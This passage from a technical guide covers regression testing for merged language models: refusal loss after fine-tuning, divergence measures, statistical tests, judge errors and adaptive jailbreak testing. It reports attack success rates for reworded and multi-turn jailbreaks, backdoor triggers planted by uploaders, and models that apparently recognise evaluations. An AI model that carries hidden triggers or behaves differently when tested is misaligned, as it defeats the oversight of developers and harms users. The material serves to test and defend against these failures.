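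This kind of edit can also affect reasoning. One meant to stop Qwen3-4B from giving in to users' false claims lowered its MATH-500 score by 5.2 points and raised its GPQA score by 3.8. In the other four combinations of edit and test, the score changed by at most 1.1 points. Unlike a new head, which would act on every token, the edit acts only on the first, so the 5.2-point loss suggests that one early choice can affect a whole solution.

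### When refusal fails before the head

The closest evidence on how replacing an output head affects refusal comes from *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and its rate of compliance with harmful requests on HEx-PHI rose from 6% to 75%. In a copy they had first trained on about 10,000 refusals, the rate rose from 0% to 60%.

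To see what had changed in the second model, they applied the final normalisation layer and the head to the hidden state after each layer. They then compared the highest logit among a list of refusal words with the highest among a list of compliance words. In the safety-trained model, the refusal logit overtook the compliance logit in the late layers. After fine-tuning, the refusal logit still rose through the network, but the compliance logit rose earlier and went higher.

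Guo and colleagues then moved hidden states between the two models at the position that produces the first token of the answer. When they moved the state that follows the last block, only the final normalisation layer and the head remained to process it. For that token, the result is the same as swapping those two parts:

| Final hidden state from | Normalisation and head from | Leading at the first token |
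|---|---|---|
| Safety-trained model | Safety-trained model | Refusal |
| Safety-trained model | Fine-tuned model | Refusal, with 96.9% of the difference restored |
| Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model | Compliance |
| Fine-tuned model | Safety-trained model | Compliance |

The outcome depends on the hidden state, not on which output head is used. Putting the safe head back into the fine-tuned model would therefore probably not restore its refusals, and the fine-tuned head would do little harm in the safe model. Consistent with this, Zong and colleagues restored refusals by transplanting MLPs into models that kept their own heads.

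Guo and colleagues conclude that the last layer is the main cause of the lost refusals. Replacing the final hidden state can't show this, because that state contains the results of every earlier layer, so the replacement would restore refusal whichever layer was damaged. Their other evidence does point to the last layers. In the final block, the curvature of the refusal loss with respect to the MLP's last matrix increased 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for the loss on a science quiz. This analysis did not include the output head.

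The experiment covers only a small difference between heads, because fine-tuning consisted of just 25 updates (five passes through 100 examples in batches of 20). The head of a pretrained model, or of one trained much longer, could differ far more. The researchers also measured only the scores for the first token and did not generate full answers from the exchanged states.

Other evidence also suggests that fine-tuned models still recognise harmful requests, but the result depends on which token is tested. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) used a probe, a simple classifier applied to hidden states, on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well after fine-tuning as before, in all 15 fine-tuned versions. At the last token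 of the chat template, where the model starts its reasoning, the separation fell to 60–70% of its original size after training on general instructions and to 80–89% after training on GSM8K. It hardly changed after training on medical questions. The head chooses the first word at this later position, so even a well-chosen head may receive a weaker signal that a request is harmful.

Guo and colleagues found remedies that leave the head in place. When they forced each answer to begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", the fine-tuned model's compliance fell from 60% to 2%. In a copy with much less safety training, compliance fell only from 86% to 35%. Further training on ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0%, so this repair is more promising than restoring the old head.

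## How to test a merged or recombined model for regressions

Averaging two models takes minutes, but nobody can reliably predict from the weights which abilities or refusals the merged model will lose. Developers therefore have to test for regressions, which are things that a parent model did well and the new model does worse. Starting with the quickest tests makes sense because a model that never stops writing needs repair before it needs a lengthy safety test.

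| Step | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. File checks | Wrong shapes, a missing head, mismatched tokens | Bad behaviour from files that are in order |
| 2. Perplexity and divergence | Broken text, unexpectedly large changes | Whether a change does harm |
| 3. Capability suites | Lost knowledge and skills | Faults in long answers, most safety changes |
| 4. Long answers | Loops, stray tags, failure to stop | Fluent answers that are wrong or harmful |
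| 5. Refusal and over-refusal | Large changes in refusal | Weakness to reworded requests |
| 6. Adaptive safety tests | Wordings that get past refusals | Attacks that nobody tried |
| 7. Probes for narrow harms | Bad advice in a parent's subject | Harm in subjects that nobody tested |

### What to compare the new model with

The merged model's score means little without scores for every parent and the starting model. All of these models need the same questions, system prompt, sampling settings, length limit and grader. The starting model needs testing even if nobody would use it, because some merge formulas implicitly include its weights as an extra parent.

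It also helps to compare a model with itself, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. He fine-tuned two small models on medical advice, some of it harmful, and had every version answer each question twice. On 180 questions about whether a model would seek more resources or influence than its task needs, two runs of the same version typically differed by about three percentage points. Because the true difference was zero, a gap of that size between a merged model and its parent could also be noise. Scores for one unchanged model also varied by up to three points between servers.

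Testing several mixing weights shows whether a result depends on the particular value chosen. A merged model's behavior can change abruptly with the mixing weight λ, as when the Qwen3 models began to write closing tags as λ went from 0.4 to 0.6. Testing λ = 0 and λ = 1 also checks the merging code, since linear interpolation should reproduce the parent models exactly at those values.

Every safety score needs a capability score beside it, because a broken model can look safe. Yang, Qian and colleagues' DARE merge wrote gibberish and fulfilled none of the harmful requests in HarmBench. It scored 4.86 on SafeChain, another safety test, the same as the working ReasonAny merge. Ma, Shi and colleagues recommend comparing safety only between models of similar capability.

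### Checking the files

The first step needs no graphics processor and takes a few minutes:

- Every matrix has the expected shape and contains no missing or infinite values.
- The configuration states correctly whether the output head and input embeddings share a matrix.
- The head and final normalisation layer come from the intended parent.
- The tokenizer turns a sample conversation, including its special tokens, into the same token numbers as the parent's tokenizer.
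- The chat template ends each turn with a token on the stop list.

Skipping the third check can spoil an entire experiment. The Hugging Face user Kurt232 published two sets of test results for merges of Microsoft's Phi-4 models. According to the notes, one set covers merges of all layers, while the merges in the other set missed the output head, which nobody could have learned from the scores alone.

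Models that descend from the same base model aren't always compatible. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that merging CodeLlama and Llama-2-Chat seriously damages performance, even though both descend from Llama 2. It cites differences in tokenization and architecture as reasons why related models may not merge well.

### Perplexity and divergence

Measuring perplexity on a few hundred ordinary texts quickly exposes a model that writes gibberish, but it can miss subtler damage because perplexity averages over tokens. If the parent model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the merged model gives them 0.25 and 1, the product is 0.25 for both. Both models therefore have a perplexity of 2, although their predictions are very different. For this reason, *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra et al., 2024) recommends also measuring how far a changed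 model's predictions have moved from the original's.

To do this, one gives both models the same text and compares their probabilities for the next token at every position. Write p for the parent's probability of a token and q for the merge's. Two common measures, each averaged over positions, are

KL divergence = Σ p log(p/q)

total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

If the parent model gives two possible tokens 60% and 40%, and the merged model gives them 45% and 55%, the total variation distance is 0.15 and the top token has changed.

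Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 models with 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies. The share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, so an average total variation of 0.05 means that about one top token in twenty changed. The conversion from KL divergence to changed tokens varied fourfold between models and kinds of text, so KL figures from different sets of texts aren't comparable.

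Felicio did not test merges, and the ratio may differ for them. A large distance from a parent is not necessarily a fault, since merges are meant to change something. The measurement is most useful on text where the merge should behave like one parent. For example, a developer could compare a merge with its safety-trained parent on that parent's refusals, and with its mathematics parent on worked solutions.

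### Capability suites

The most common tool for the third step is the *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, an open-source program with standard versions of many benchmarks. Hitit and colleagues ran it on their merges of public fine-tunes and, as good controls, on every starting model and fine-tune. However, they used no chat template and ran mostly multiple-choice tests, so a faulty template or stop token would probably not have affected the scores.

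MergeBench is a suite designed for merged models. It covers instruction following, mathematics, languages, programming and safety, and includes 40 specialised models to merge. He, Zeng and colleagues divide the merge's score on each task by the specialist's score and average the results:

normalised score = (1/n) Σ (merge's score / specialist's score)

A value of 1 means the merge matches the specialists on average. A merge that matches four specialists but reaches only half the score of the fifth still averages 0.9, so the separate ratios matter more than the average.

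The tests in a suite also differ in precision. MergeBench has 5,000 problems from the MATH competition set but only 164 from HumanEval+, a programming test. For a model that solves half the problems in each, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points on MATH and 7.7 on HumanEval+.

Benchmark scores are misleading if a parent model trained on the test questions. The merged model may inherit memorised answers and look more skilled than it is, or it may lose them and score lower without losing any useful skill. Newly written questions avoid both problems. If a model scores much higher on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, it may have memorised the old answers.

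Choosing a merge by its benchmark score causes a similar error. *Evolutionary Model Merging with MergeKit* (Goddard, 2024) describes an automatic search that tries more than 100 merges by default. Suppose that 100 merges each have a true accuracy of 70% and each answer 500 questions. Each score then has a standard error of about two points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 100 scores would be about five points too high. The real effect is smaller because merges that answer the same questions make many of the same mistakes. The chosen merge still needs a final test on questions that were not used in the search.

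Goddard, who wrote mergekit, used custom tasks in his example and discouraged optimising directly for leaderboard scores. Kaplan's study shows how much selection can affect the size of a measured drop. In a preliminary run, one kind of behaviour dropped by about 18 points, and he chose it for closer study. When he tested it with new questions, the drop was 12 points.

### Counting changed answers

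Average scores can hide changed answers, as Harmon and colleagues' counts of forgotten and gained questions showed. Suppose a parent model and a merged model answer the same 500 questions. If the merged model misses 30 questions the parent got right but correctly answers 30 others the parent missed, accuracy is unchanged even though 60 answers, or 12%, have changed.

Many of a model's answers can change even when its overall accuracy barely does. Dutta and colleagues compressed several models by storing their weights less precisely. Accuracy generally changed by no more than two points, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, two of the compression methods changed 12% to 30% of answers.

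Suppose a merged model changes 60 of its parent's answers on a test, including 30 that the parent got right and the merged model gets wrong. If a second run of the parent also changes about 60 answers, the merge has probably done nothing unusual. If the second run changes only ten, the developer should read the 30 lost answers. They could all concern one subject, or all be in a format the grader can't parse.

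McNemar's test is the general form of the calculation used earlier for SkillSafe-Bench. It shows whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain, and ignores the questions on which both models were right or both were wrong. With b losses and c gains, the test statistic for larger counts is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With fewer than 25 changes, it is better to calculate the probability exactly, as in the SkillSafe-Bench example. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a study of programs that detect AI-written text, uses this cut-off.

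With 30 losses and 30 gains, the test finds no difference. With 40 losses and 20 gains, accuracy falls by four points and the statistic is 6.0, which gives a p-value of about 0.014. Someone who saw only the two averages, say 70% and 66%, would have to treat them as independent samples. The p-value would then be about 0.17, so the loss would look like noise.

A sizeable difference can also be weak evidence. Ma, Shi and colleagues compared two repairs of the same unsafe merge using an automated search for harmful wordings. One repaired model fulfilled 36% of 50 requests and the other 24%. They differed on 18 requests, of which the first model fulfilled 12 and the second 6. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would have a 24% probability.

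A non-significant result also doesn't prove that nothing changed. To show how large a change could still be hidden, Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. In the example with 30 losses and 30 gains, the standard error is √60/500, or 1.55 points. Multiplying by 1.645 gives a range of about 2.5 points either way. A larger loss of accuracy is therefore unlikely, but a loss of two points remains quite possible.

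Repeated answers and answers to related questions are not independent evidence. Fifty requests, each worded ten ways, are closer to 50 independent observations than to 500. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results, notes that standard errors can more than triple when the calculation accounts for this grouping.

Running many tests also produces false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 64% chance of failing at least one. With the 500 measures that Cohere tracked for Command A, the expected number of false alarms would be about 25. Testers can reasonably treat the first round as a screen, then repeat any apparent regression on new questions.

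### Long answers

A merge can pass every multiple-choice test and still be unable to finish an answer. The fourth step is to have each model write at least a few hundred long answers, with the chat template and length limit that users will have. Simple programs can then measure:

- the share of answers that reach the length limit;
- the share that end with a proper stop token;
- the share with exactly one closing tag after the reasoning;
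- how often a sequence of, say, ten words recurs within an answer;
- the median and the longest answer lengths.

Comparing answer lengths with those of the parent models is essential, because long answers are normal for a reasoning model but a fault in a direct-answer model. Reading some of the longest answers also helps, since a program that detects loops can wrongly flag repeated formulas in a proof.

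According to Goddard, merged models often follow no single prompt style, so he included a test of a few hundred prompts that checks whether a model produces the end-of-text token after a completed response. The test runs quickly because it is multiple-choice. But the completed responses come from the test data, so a model could pass and still fail to stop after its own, less tidy text.

Grading software can hide faults in long answers or report faults that aren't there. Since July 2025, the Language Model Evaluation Harness has had an option to remove a model's written reasoning before scoring, using a user-specified token to find where the reasoning ends. As described earlier, this fails when a merged model reasons without writing that token, so testers should report the share of answers missing the token alongside accuracy.

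Evaluators should also count unfinished answers separately. Kaplan gave his reasoning model up to 8,000 tokens per reply, asked again up to three times if it ran out, and reported these failures separately. Otherwise, a model's failure to stop looks like lost knowledge if the grader marks unfinished answers as wrong, or like safe behavior if it marks them as refusals.

The choice of questions can also hide faults. Kurt232's test data contain only questions that a reasoning model had answered in fewer than 1,000 tokens. Tests on these questions need little compute, but they will rarely reveal a loop that begins after 3,000 tokens.

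### Refusal, over-refusal and sample size

The fifth step uses fixed lists of harmful and harmless requests. MergeBench includes 410 requests from HarmBench and 1,730 from WildGuardTest, and scores both by how often the model refuses. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both, but would do badly on the 450 prompts in XSTest, MergeBench's over-refusal test.

A clean result on a short list is weaker than it looks. If a model fulfils a share r of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent requests is

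(1 − r)ⁿ

If a model fails on 1% of requests, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 requests is 4.9%. A model with no failures in 300 requests could therefore have a true failure rate of about 1%. With no failures in 50, the true rate could be almost 6%. These limits apply only to requests like those tested.

Detecting a rise takes more requests. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, the required number is

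n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / difference²

Suppose the parent model fulfils 5% of harmful requests and the merged model fulfils 10%. If each model answers a different set of requests, the variance is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.1375, and n is about 430 requests per model.

If both models answer the same requests, the variance is the share of requests on which they differ, minus the squared difference in rates. If 7% of requests change from refused to fulfilled and 2% change the other way, the variance is 0.09 − 0.0025 = 0.0875, and about 275 requests are enough. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found a similar advantage on a public leaderboard, where the paired calculation typically needed less than half as many questions across 40 pairs of models. Kotawala also warns that three common calculation tools can give half the correct number of questions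 if the user incorrectly adapts their results for unrelated samples to paired data.

Many safety tests are small. Kaplan used 35 HarmBench questions and calculated that the smallest change the test could reliably detect was 11 to 23 percentage points. Halving that minimum takes four times as many questions.

### Errors by the judge

Mistakes by the model that judges a safety test can change both the measured level of harm and the apparent effect of a merge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, describe the relation:

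observed rate = F + (T − F) × true rate

Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and mistakenly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful answers rises from 5% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 9.25% to 13.5%, which is 4.25 points instead of five.

A comparison is still useful if the judge makes the same errors on both models, and Kaplan relies on this argument. But a merge can change the style or format of answers, and the judge may then make different errors. If the false-alarm rate F rises to 10% for the merge while the true rate stays at 5%, the observed rate rises from 9.25% to 14%, and the merge wrongly appears less safe. The opposite happened with the mathematics merges in SkillSafe-Bench, where fewer false alarms made two models look safer.

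The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from the parent and from the merge, without knowing which is which. T and F can then be estimated separately for each model, and the formula reversed:

true rate = (observed rate − F) / (T − F)

Feng and colleagues use a small labelled set to check whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. They also allow for uncertainty in T and F, which can be large when few labelled answers are harmful.

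Automatic judges do worst on difficult cases. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses 240 answers, chosen to include more of those on which automatic judges disagreed. Two people agreed after discussion that 132 were clearly safe or clearly harmful. GPT-4o matched their verdict on 103 of these (about 78%) and Llama Guard on 102 (about 77%). The other 108 were ambiguous even to people. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit based on 6,442 labelled answers, found that standard judges significantly overestimate how often attacks succeed. One reason is that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the answers the judges were trained on. A model damaged by merging may produce such text without any attack.

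### Adaptive safety tests

The sixth step is necessary because SkillSafe-Bench showed that models with similar results on fixed prompts can differ greatly in how well they resist a persistent tester. It also takes more compute, since the benchmark's automated search calculates gradients over 100 or 500 steps for each request.

Testing with a set of rewordings takes less work, but the result can depend on very few of them. When Ma, Shi and colleagues tried each of their six prompts separately on a Qwen merge, two got harmful answers to 74% and 62% of requests, while the other four got them to between 6% and 14%. A test using only those four would have made the merge look fairly robust.

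An elaborate attack can miss a regression that fixed prompts reveal. With fixed prompts, the original Qwen model fulfilled 20% of requests, and its merge with an uncensored model fulfilled 46%. In a multi-turn attack, where the tester approaches the harmful request gradually over a conversation, the original fulfilled 20% and the merge 14%. It is therefore better to use at least two kinds of attack, give every model the same number of attempts, and count a request as unsafe if any attack succeeds.

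### Probes for narrow harms

The last step is to check for harmful answers to ordinary questions. These questions need to include the subjects each parent model was trained on, because a merge can remove a parent's broad misalignment but leave the harmful behaviour it learned directly. If a parent was trained on medical data, the test needs questions that a patient or doctor might ask and a grader who can recognise bad medical advice.

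Kaplan's experiments show that a standard test can easily miss such harm. He fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical answers, varying the share that was harmful, and tested each version with its written reasoning on and off. The table shows how often each version gave harmful advice on medical questions outside its training data. It also shows the change in well-behaved answers about seeking resources or influence, compared with a version trained only on good advice.

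| Harmful share of training data | Harmful advice, reasoning on | Reasoning off | Change in good behaviour, reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 25% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | 2% | 42% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 100% | 7% | 54% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers looked normal with reasoning on but gave harmful advice in response to 42% of questions with reasoning off. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change. None of these models was a merge, but the result is relevant to blends of direct-answer and reasoning models, whose answers may contain much or little reasoning depending on λ. Each blend needs safety tests in every reasoning mode that users can select.

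The figures in the table are probably too low. When tested on answers of known quality, Kaplan's judge flagged 77% of the harmful ones and none of the good ones. If it was equally accurate on the model's own answers, the formula above corrects 42% to 0.42/0.77, or about 55%.

Kaplan also compared the harmful fine-tunes with a fine-tune on good advice, which separates the effect of harmful data from the effect of training in general. A developer can add a similar control for a merge by merging the same starting model with a harmless donor of similar size, then checking whether the suspect donor does more damage.

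Choosing which subjects to test is difficult because an uploader may not disclose what a parent model was trained on, and a malicious uploader may have hidden a harmful response behind a trigger phrase. Developers can start with the subjects in the parent's description and its strongest benchmark results, then add those where bad advice would do serious harm, such as medicine, money and computer security. This only checks for known problems, so a clean result can't rule out others.

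### What practitioners document

The instructions for mergekit contain very little about testing. Arcee AI explains how to write the configuration, run the merge and upload the result "when you have a merged model you're happy with", but includes no step for evaluating the model. The program also writes a model card, the description that accompanies a model on Hugging Face, which the user may publish unchanged. This card can contain little more than the merge method, the parent models and the configuration. Other people can use it to rebuild the merge, but not to find out what the merged model does worse than its parents.

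Goddard's tutorial goes further, because its search tests every candidate merge and checks whether it stops generating text when it should. The search still measures only the tasks that the user chose. In the tutorial's example, those are spatial reasoning and stopping, so the search could select a merge that no longer refuses harmful requests.

Research papers document more testing, though few cover the whole sequence of tests. Hitit and colleagues did not test refusals, even though their collection included a model modified to remove them. Ma, Shi and colleagues ran several kinds of attack but relied mostly on one mathematics test to measure capability. MergeBench covers both capability and safety, but its safety tests use fixed prompts.

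Evaluations often omit error bars. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing standard errors and question-by-question differences between models. This matters when the gap between models is small. Kotawala found that 11 of 40 model comparisons on one leaderboard had too few questions to reliably detect a difference of the reported size.

Cohere has described its tests of merged models in unusual detail. But the published scores for its Command A model come from after it was trained further following the merges, so outsiders can't tell how much damage the merges did or how much the later training repaired.

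Even thorough release tests can miss regressions if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Kaplan cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. In his own experiments, drift was no lower on the questions that looked most like tests, but he could not rule out that test recognition had an effect. Developers can reduce this risk by taking some test questions from real use, with personal details removed, and, if the model will act as an agent, by testing it on agent tasks as well as in chat.
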